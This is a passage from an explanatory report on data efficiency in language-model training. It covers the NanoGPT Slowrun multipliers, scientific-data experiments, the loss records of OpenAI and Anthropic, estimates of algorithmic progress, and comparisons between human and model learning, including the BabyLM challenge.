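| June | q0, with 480 snapshots from five training runs | 2.987 | 12.9 | – |

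Averaging eight models lowered the loss by 0.138, the largest single improvement, but took more than eight times as much computation. The two changes to the network's design in early March lowered the loss by another 0.079 with only 6 percent more GPU time. Between March 19 and April 23, GPU time tripled while the multiplier rose only from 10.1 to 12.1.

Q Labs announced the tenfold result in another post titled *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). The winning entry, an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each (18 billion in total), matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens.

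The one-hour track shows what contestants can do without large ensembles. Nineteen successive changes had lowered its loss from 3.402 to 3.195 by April 26, which raises the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1. The largest change, which lowered the loss by 0.027, replaced lookup tables that held many of the opening model's parameters with values computed from the input. The next largest, at 0.026, reshuffled the training text every epoch. Changes to the network's design account for a little over 40 percent of the total improvement. Better shuffling accounts for about a sixth, as does averaging the parameters of one run over time.

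The contest has led to entries that use more compute, but these algorithmic changes have also greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. On March 5, reaching a loss of 3.166 on the unlimited track took 85 GPU-hours. On May 4, an entry on the two-hour track reached 3.144 in 16 GPU-hours.

Every record is chosen by its score on the same held-out text, so some changes may suit that text by luck. This could explain a few of the smallest improvements, such as one of 0.002 on the one-hour track, but is unlikely to explain a total fall of more than 0.4.

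### Two baselines and a steep curve

Q Labs announced multipliers at different times using different baselines. It first estimated that the opening recipe was about 2.4 times as data-efficient as modded-nanogpt, the code behind the speedrun, and within days it put the best entry at 5.5 times. The later figures of 10 and 12.9 use nanochat as the baseline. On the nanochat curve, the opening loss of 3.402 corresponds to a multiplier of 3.9, and the first week's averaged models range from 5.2 to 6.9. The improvement on this single scale is therefore 3.3-fold, from 3.9 to 12.9, rather than the 5.4-fold obtained by comparing 2.4 with 12.9.

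Nanochat is also a fairly weak reference for so little text. The best of its three model sizes reaches a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens. The model used in *q0* reaches 3.80 after one pass over the same amount of text, a multiplier of 2.3 before any text is repeated. After four passes, its loss is 3.365 and the multiplier is 4.0. Better design and tuning therefore explain some of the gain, and would presumably help a model trained on fresh text too.

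The factor of 2.3 probably doesn't fully apply to the larger multipliers. Nanochat's default is about 10.5 training tokens per parameter, according to a guide on Mintlify, and even the smallest reference model has over 100 million parameters. At 100 million tokens, all three models are far outside the range the recipe was designed for, so the curve is likely to be weakest there. The multipliers above 10 depend on the part of the curve beyond 1 billion tokens, where the reference models are better trained. A cleaner test would be to train the improved model once on 1 billion fresh tokens and use that result as the baseline.

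Kim and colleagues tuned the number of epochs in their baseline, and their best ensemble had a multiplier of 3.75. Their corpus and models were different, so the gap between 3.75 and 12.9 doesn't measure the progress made since. Much of the gap may come from the choice of baseline.

The curve is also uneven. Its loss falls by 0.020 between 1.4 billion and 1.6 billion tokens and then by 0.034 over the next 200 million, whereas a smooth curve would keep flattening. An error of 0.01 in the relevant part of the curve would change the multiplier of 12.9 by more than 0.5.

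Multipliers based on test questions are noisier still. The longer q0 run averaged 66.0 percent on three tests, which corresponds to a multiplier of 16.0. But on PIQA, one of the three, it scored half a point lower than the shorter run, and this alone cut the multiplier for that test from 17.0 to 14.7. The reference models did slightly worse on ARC-Easy with 1.2 billion tokens than with 1 billion. The accuracy results confirm that a lower loss led to better answers, but they are too noisy to show whether the gain is 12-fold or 16-fold.

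### The price of using less text

The shorter q0 run has 1.8 billion parameters and processes 25.6 billion tokens over 256 epochs. That takes about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOPs by the 6ND rule (6 × 1.8 billion × 25.6 billion). The looped layers and the teacher bring the total to roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOPs.

The run's loss of 3.003 matches that of a nanochat model trained on 1.2 billion tokens. The largest reference model has about 1 billion parameters, so one pass over that much text takes at most about 7 × 10^18 FLOPs. By the simple count, q0 uses at least 40 times as much computation to match a model trained on 12 times as much text. Including the repeated layers and the teacher raises the factor to about 100 or more.

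The opening entry's price is about $1.90 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the March 19 record cost about $1,350 and the April 23 record about $4,200. The guide on Mintlify lists a nanochat run that used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOPs in about three hours. At the same speed on eight GPUs, the reference run with 1.2 billion tokens would take about half an hour and cost less than $10.

It isn't worth paying $4,200 to avoid using another billion tokens of web text, because that text is almost free. Spending that much makes sense only where more data doesn't exist or costs much more than computation. Some scientific data meets this condition, and Q Labs tried the methods on such data next.

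### Molecules, DNA and crystals

Satheesh and colleagues give several examples of how scarce scientific data can be. Chemists must synthesize and test a compound to measure its properties, and MoleculeNet, one of the largest public collections of such measurements, has only 1,500 to 450,000 labeled molecules per task. Just over 2 million crystal structures are public, and simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer. Public databases hold about 60 trillion bases of DNA, but the main curated collection of reference genomes covers only about 2,400 eukaryotic species (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants).

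A language model can learn from molecules, DNA and crystals because each can be written as text. A molecule is written as a string of characters for its atoms and bonds, DNA as a sequence drawn from four letters, and a crystal as a list of atoms and their positions in a repeating lattice. For each kind of data, the researchers started from an established model and training recipe, used the same data, and calculated how much unique data the established recipe would need to match their result.

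| Data | Baseline | Largest data multiplier | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | MLM-Scaling | 56 | Beats NovoMolGen, trained on about 350 times as much data, on all eight MoleculeNet tasks |
| Eukaryotic DNA | Scaled-down Evo 2 | 24 | Matches HybriDNA, trained on about 800 times as much data, on a set of genome tasks |
| Crystals | CrystaLLM | 24 | Beats CrystaLLM on Matbench, a set of materials tasks, with only 10 million unique tokens |

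The recipe combines looped layers with the main parts of q0, but gives the 64 snapshots from each run equal weight instead of learned weights. The design is nearly the same for all three kinds of data. The molecular runs use cycles from the start, while the DNA and crystal runs keep the learning rate at its peak for the first half of training. The number of loops also varies. The crystal model has 113 million parameters, but looping makes it perform as much computation per token as an ordinary model with about 300 million.

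On 20 million unique molecular tokens, a baseline with well-tuned repetition reached a loss of 0.6095. The new recipe's individual snapshots leveled off near 0.600, and averaging all 64 lowered the loss to 0.5935. Averaging accounted for about 40 percent of the improvement, and better individual models accounted for the rest. The ensemble was already ahead of the baseline after 16 epochs.

The total improvement is only 0.016, less than 3 percent of the loss. Such a small drop can still be worth a lot of data if adding data barely lowers the baseline's loss. If doubling the data lowered the baseline's loss by 0.01, a drop of 0.016 would be worth 3 times the data. If doubling lowered it by only 0.003, the same drop would be worth 40 times the data. The multiplier of 56 for molecules is therefore not evidence that the recipe works four times as well on them as on web text.

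The gains also appear on practical tasks, which makes them unlikely to be an artifact of the loss measure. Without fine-tuning, the DNA models beat scaled-down versions of Evo 2 trained on 40 times as much data. The crystal models matched CrystaLLM models trained on 15 to 24 times as much data, and eventually surpassed one trained on the full CrystaLLM corpus. After fine-tuning, the new models beat their baselines on the standard tasks for all three kinds of data.

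The factors of 350 and 800 in the table deserve less weight than the multipliers, because NovoMolGen and HybriDNA are different systems and nobody knows how well they would have done with less data. If NovoMolGen's results stopped improving long before it had trained on its whole corpus, most of the 350-fold difference means little.

The practical value also differs between the three. The multiplier for molecules counts unlabeled strings used in pretraining, which are evidently plentiful, since NovoMolGen had hundreds of times as many. Measured properties are scarce, and better pretraining helps with that shortage only indirectly. For crystals, the pretraining data itself is limited, so a 24-fold gain is more useful there.

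The researchers removed one part of the recipe at a time and retrained the molecular models to see which parts matter. Snapshot averaging and looping produced most of the gain. Looping mattered more as the data set grew, while learning from the previous snapshot helped most when data was scarcest. This suggests that large and small corpora will need different recipes, and that some of the current gains will shrink as data sets grow.

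### Independent evidence and larger data sets

Most of these results come from one laboratory, but anyone with the hardware can repeat the contest records, because Q Labs publishes the script for each one. Eleven contributors set the records listed up to early May. Separate studies by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues have confirmed the benefit of ensembling. The results on scientific data are newer and have less support of this kind.

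The size of the data sets is a more serious limitation. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens because that is small enough for contestants to try radical ideas, and it says how the methods behave at larger scale is an open question. Two studies provide some evidence from data sets about ten times larger. Kim and colleagues found that better regularization alone kept a multiplier of about 2 up to 1.6 billion tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1 billion unique tokens, reports that training on repeated text improves when researchers retune settings usually chosen for a single pass. It also reports that batches larger than the ideal size can be the better choice when time is short. Neither study tests the full combination of methods behind the multiplier of 12.9.

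The computation required will also limit how far the recipe can go. The q0 model has 18 parameters for every unique token. If a developer keeps that ratio and the 256 epochs, ten times as much text requires ten times as many parameters and training tokens, and so 100 times as much computation. By the simple count, 1 billion tokens would take 2.8 × 10^22 FLOPs and 5 trillion would take about 7 × 10^29, which is seven times the computation that Vegesna and colleagues assumed for their quadrillion-parameter models. A developer with a very large corpus would have to use fewer epochs or smaller models, and the multiplier under those conditions is unknown.

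## Data efficiency in frontier models

Leading AI companies train on thousands of times as much text as most of the experiments described so far used, and they publish little about how they do it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released records of their models' loss after pretraining. Loss has been falling faster in 2026, especially at OpenAI, but the records don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning more from the same text. In a small experiment that separated the causes, better text accounted for more of the progress than better training methods did.

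### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out code from its codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the later model.

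*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On this fit, which excludes an internal OpenAI model, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since put the speedup at 4 to 10 times, depending on how it fits the trend.

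Loss fell slowly and unevenly before 2026. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than the fitted line falls in three years, and then hardly changed. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

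The measurement may account for some of the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and the record may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4's losses on a 100-token passage add up to 91 nats, or 0.91 nats per token. If the new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has a loss of 1.01 nats per token. Without a correction, the record would understate progress around 2024. This would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out data set is small.

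A test on code might also exaggerate newer models' progress if they train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on code, web text and other material. Losses on the different kinds of text correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of text matters little. But none of the 19 models was trained on OpenAI's code, and OpenAI's newer models may have learned from code much like the test set.

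### What scaling alone would predict

Loss falls when a developer uses more computation, a larger model, more text, or better text, so a falling loss alone does not show data efficiency. OpenAI changed several of these between models, and its chart shows only dates and losses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOPs in place of dates.

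The corrected Chinchilla constants can be used to estimate roughly how much extra computation could reduce the loss, although they come from much smaller models trained on web text. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the reducible part of the loss shrinks as C^−0.18, where C is the training computation. The irreducible loss for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table shows results for two assumed values.

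| Assumed loss floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Extra computation needed | Extra text needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 7 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times | 6 times |

Frontier computation is growing fivefold a year. At that rate, it increases 7-fold in a little over a year and 41-fold in about two years and four months. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so ordinary scaling could account for the entire fall in loss since then, without any improvement in data efficiency.

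Steady scaling does not explain the timing. It removes the same percentage of the reducible loss each year, so the yearly drops should get smaller, as Cotra and Denain note standard scaling laws would predict. If computation grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by about 25 percent a year. Starting from a loss of 0.9, the first-year drop would be 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the irreducible loss. Loss has fallen somewhat faster than this since February 2026, at 0.156 a year, but it fell far more slowly before then, at 0.022 a year. The earlier slow years therefore need explaining at least as much as the recent fast one.

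### Delayed scaling and two years of research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers one explanation for both periods. gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, says it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That is close to the break in METR's fit.

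gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to solve its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

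The loss record is consistent with this account. Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year, which is not unusual for a company whose computation is growing. If gw is right, the rate since February 2026 partly reflects a backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through it. (Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks a wave of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.)

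Anthropic's loss curve also gives gw's account some support. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published the curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear. METR attributes part of the difference to earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable. But if a new method had suddenly improved pretraining across the industry, the two curves would probably have bent more similarly.

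None of this shows what the two years of research consisted of. The research could have included better regularization, repeated text or synthetic documents, all of which improve data efficiency. It could also have been mostly work on keeping very large training runs stable, which lets developers use more computation but doesn't help the model learn more from each token.

### Why loss and test scores diverge

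METR found no sudden jump in either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, or its own index, though one might have been expected if the models suddenly became much better at predicting text. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested this may be because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise scores while the underlying model's loss hardly changes. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

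There is good evidence that scores can rise in this way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's ECI scores with almost no change in loss. Scores also kept rising during OpenAI's flat period. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 that December.

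The capability trends also changed at different times from the loss trends. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that each speedup came from the company scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI found a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four capability measures. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

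Ivanov used 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to estimate how much models improve apart from their pretraining loss. A linear formula based on loss and release date explains 90 percent of the variation in their ECI scores. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points gained each year by the best open models. So roughly half of the improvement does not show up in loss. The split may differ for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

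Rising scores are therefore poor evidence that a model learned more from its text. Loss is a better measure of pretraining, but it doesn't measure gains in how much models learn from each problem or attempt during reinforcement learning.

### Better text and better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated two of the causes directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and text collection to represent the state of the art. They trained models on combinations of recipes and collections from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOPs per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb.

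A model does better on text that resembles its training data, so loss on a single held-out text would not have been a fair comparison. The models were compared on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than losses, so runs were repeated with different random seeds.

At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. A model that added separate effects for the recipe and the text explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so each generally helped without the other.

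The factor of 12.0 comes from changing the examples, so it does not measure how much more data-efficient algorithms became. The recipe factor of 3.7 is closer to a measure of progress in learning algorithms. With the Chinchilla split, a recipe that needs 3.7 times less computation needs about 1.9 times less text, which is a modest gain in data efficiency for six years of public research.

The experiment also provides little evidence about training on scarce text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOPs would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection has enough text to train this model without repetition, so methods that reduce overfitting would have had little chance to help.

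Patel and Han give two reasons why frontier models may be different. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, while large ones may be able to learn from a larger, lower-quality collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would then have to repeat dozens of times. And many improvements to models matter mainly because they make larger training runs possible. A method that keeps a huge run from failing may save almost nothing at 10^19 FLOPs. The recipe factor could therefore understate what better recipes have done for frontier models.

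### Progress with the data and model size fixed

Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate the effect of better training recipes. Speedrun entries must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb with at most about 124 million active parameters, so the type of text and the model size stay nearly constant. Gundlach estimates that the computation needed for GPT-2-style training fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total.

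By comparison, Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 works out to 1.24 a year. The contest probably explains part of the gap, because contestants tune their methods for one small model and one loss target, and some of the results may not carry over to other settings. Gundlach's earlier experiments with individual innovations gave a 2.85-fold gain for 2019 to 2023, or about 1.3 a year, which is much closer to Patel and Han's figure. For small models, a range of 1.2 to 1.6 a year seems reasonable.

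The two studies agree more closely on text. Gundlach attributes roughly another 10-fold saving to better data and better ways of using it, compared with Patel and Han's 12-fold. But Gundlach's figure includes choosing the right amount of text and avoiding unnecessary repetition. Better text quality alone, with the amount held fixed, probably accounts for a factor of only 2 to 4.

GPT-2 shows why such savings in computation do not necessarily mean greater data efficiency. Its largest version processed an estimated 100 billion tokens, making roughly ten passes over about 10 billion unique tokens. A later replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its accuracy on the HellaSwag test after processing fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, less than a third as many. But the replication made only one pass, so it may have used up to three times as much unique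 text as GPT-2. The number of passes GPT-2 made is uncertain by about a factor of three, but any saving in unique text was certainly much smaller than the saving in computation.

### Estimates for frontier models

Estimates based on larger models are higher and much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 64 to 1.5 times.

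An Epoch AI newsletter surveys such estimates and gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, including reinforcement learning and other later training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. It argues that better data probably explains much of the measured progress. Another part comes from methods whose benefits grow with scale. In one experiment, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. As companies train larger models, the same method saves more computation, so progress can look fast even without new methods.

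*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year after a first model reaches it. The estimate depends heavily on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used so much computation for their level of ability that later models look very efficient next to them.

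The table puts these estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What changes besides the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24 | Little |
| Gundlach, fixed type of data and model size | 1.6 | Little |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Text and scale |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 | Text, scale and later training |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16 to 60 | Text, scale, later training and the choice of starting model |

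All of these measure compute efficiency. Gundlach's estimate comes closest to data efficiency, because it mostly reflects single-pass training at a nearly fixed model size. The loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic mix compute efficiency, data efficiency and scaling. Only experiments that hold the unique text fixed, such as those of Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun, measure data efficiency directly.

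### What companies could publish to settle the question

The most useful addition to the loss records would be each model's training computation, parameter count, unique tokens and number of epochs. Reporting loss per byte of text would remove the doubt about tokenizers. With these figures, outsiders could check whether the drop in 2026 is larger than expected from scaling alone.

The usual calculation of efficiency gains does not separate new methods from methods that only work well at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a test that would, using made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect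 of scale, the company would also train a model with the 2026 recipe and only 10^25 FLOPs. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that model, the gain at the 2025 scale is 2.5.

This test measures compute efficiency, and the newer recipe may come with newer text. To measure data efficiency, a company would need to calculate a data multiplier, using the same fixed collection for both recipes and tuning the old recipe's epochs and weight decay for each amount of text. It should count any generated documents as part of the new method and note what text their generator was trained on. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the multiplier shrinks as the collection grows, which matters most for frontier models. Davidson suspects companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so they may have done many of the necessary training runs.

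## How AI and human learning compare

Leading language models train on roughly 100,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters by adulthood. This ratio does not directly measure how much learning algorithms could improve, because people and models differ in their senses, starting points and breadth of knowledge. The BabyLM challenge allows a closer comparison by limiting models to at most 100 million words of training data. Its best models score fairly close to people on a standard grammar test but little above chance on tests of everyday knowledge.

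### How large the gap is

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over the roughly 100,000 waking hours in 18 years, that gives 200 million words, or 250 million tokens, which Patel rounds to 200 million. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower range for children of 2 million to 7 million words a year, which would come to 45 million to 160 million tokens by age 18.

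Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person. Vegesna and colleagues describe the gap as 1,000,000-fold, but the 30 trillion tokens in their comparison give a ratio of 150,000. A ratio of a million would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, or a person who has encountered only 30 million. Patel gets close to a million by assuming that some models train on hundreds of trillions of tokens. The indexed web holds only about 510 trillion, much of it of poor quality, so a training set that large would probably include repeated passes over the same text, generated text or attempts made during reinforcement learning.

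None of these ratios is a data multiplier, because people and models never reach the same result. Language models from 2022 predicted the next token better than people do, so people would look like the worse learners if judged by validation loss. But people need far less practice than models do to learn to drive a car or operate an unfamiliar robot arm.

### Better learning or more data

Patel argues that AI has advanced mainly because developers have broadened and improved its training data, and that it is unclear whether models learn much more from each example than they did a few years ago. On this view, reinforcement learning is largely a way to produce data, since the model learns from the best of its attempts at a task. It makes hundreds or thousands of these attempts, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

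This works only if the model already has some chance of success, so companies also pay experts to demonstrate each skill. Patel cites job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Patel also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He infers that data must be driving most of the progress, because competitors can train on a model's answers but can't tell from them how its developer trained it. The small gap is weak evidence for this, since training methods also spread through published research. The experiment by Patel and Han, in which newer text saved more computation than newer training recipes, supports the argument more directly. The Slowrun shows that algorithms can learn much more from a fixed body of text, but nobody outside the leading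 companies knows how much those companies use such methods.

### What people bring to learning

One objection is that people learn from much more than language. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens has received only 300 times as much data as a person.

Counting bits instead of tokens can reverse the comparison, so that a person receives more data than a language model. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated from recordings of guinea-pig eyes that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. That adds up to 3.6 × 10^15 bits over 100,000 waking hours. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits per token, contains 1.2 × 10^14 bits, one-thirtieth as much.

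However, people blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. So neither sight nor hearing can be essential to learning efficiently. But blind and deaf people still touch things, move around and see or feel the results of their actions. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, but a model in pretraining can't choose its next example.

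Evolution also gives people a head start. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, while the largest models take up terabytes. Patel concludes that the genome cannot hold the equivalent of a trained model, and that evolution more likely produced a good learning procedure and good goals for it. But even a small amount of built-in knowledge can replace a lot of data, as with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's altered puzzles.

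Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people rely on what they already know. When the researchers changed a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and monsters, the time players needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Similar changes to a smaller game hardly affected a learning program that started without that knowledge.

Prior knowledge explains less about how many examples a learner needs to add a skill later. Patel points out that an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors, while a model that has finished pretraining still needs examples from many experts.

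Models also cover far more subjects and languages than any one person, which could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if a model had to learn everything that 1,000 people had heard and read, with no overlap between them, that would be 200 billion tokens at 200 million each, or 1/150 of 30 trillion.

### Learning within a prompt

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours can draw on 16 years of experience, so a fairer comparison may be how quickly a model learns something new after pretraining. Language models can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters. For tasks like these, a model may need no more new material than a person does. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill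 c accepts Patel's figure but argues that it measures "the wrong loop".

In-context learning is not a complete substitute for human learning, because what the model learned disappears with the prompt unless further training puts it into the parameters. The ability also seems to require a lot of pretraining data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did not emerge reliably in models trained on the challenge's small corpora. The paper cites Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that the circuits in-context learning depends on develop only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel's estimate for a person. More data-efficient training might produce the ability sooner, and checking for this would be a good test of whether such training makes models learn more like people.

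### Buying or generating the missing data

Poor data efficiency may matter little commercially, because a company can train a model once and then run many copies. Suppose it costs $10,000 to train a person for a job and $10 million to train a model. If copies of the model do the work of 100,000 people, training costs $100 for each person's worth of work. Patel makes this argument for common office tasks, where companies can buy demonstrations or generate practice problems.

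It applies less well to work that keeps presenting unfamiliar problems. Patel considers software engineering an example and expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data will slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it.

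### Training models on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge has two main English tracks, with limits of 100 million and 10 million words. The larger limit is about the number of words a 13-year-old may have encountered, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Entrants can choose any model and assemble their own text. The official 100-million-word corpus includes 29 million words of speech involving children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film and television subtitles, and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia.

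Since 2025, a model in the BabyLM challenge may process at most ten times its track's word limit, counting repeats. Charpentier and colleagues explain that the rule exists because children do not hear the same material dozens or hundreds of times, and because unlimited repetition favored teams with more computing power. The 2026 challenge added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

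The main grammar test is BLiMP, which Hotta and colleagues also used for their looped models. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), individual people score close to 90 percent, and a group's combined judgments score 96 percent. The best model in their review, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 81 percent when trained on 10 million words and 86 percent when trained on 100 million. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

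Knowledge and reasoning are much harder to learn from so little text. The table shows two models from the 100-million-word track in 2026 and the organizers' GPT-2 baseline. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) built a model that processes relations between words partly separately from the words themselves. It ranked 6th of 55 when they reported their results. The model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) learns to divide words into tokens as it trains.

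| Test | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | Relational model | Segmental model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| Properties of new concepts (COMPS) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 57.8 |
| Tracking objects as they move | 20.0 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Everyday physical actions (GlobalPIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |

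The relational model scored 59.5 on world knowledge, the highest in the track at the time. Object-tracking scores vary a lot between training runs. Another model by Brasoveanu and colleagues scored about 21 with two random seeds and 34 with a third, so some models of this size can learn part of the skill.

Results are similar with a tenth as much text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research system developed the top model in the 10-million-word track as of September 8, 2026. The best scores among the leading models it compares were 73 on BLiMP and 41 on GlobalPIQA.

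The models have weak spots even in grammar. Bazin and colleagues cite a model trained on 10 million words that scored 65 percent on a test of constructions children rarely hear. Models were close to chance at judging how to form certain questions, and training on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Models trained on 100 million words also do much worse than children on a test of conversational rules, such as giving as much information as the listener needs.

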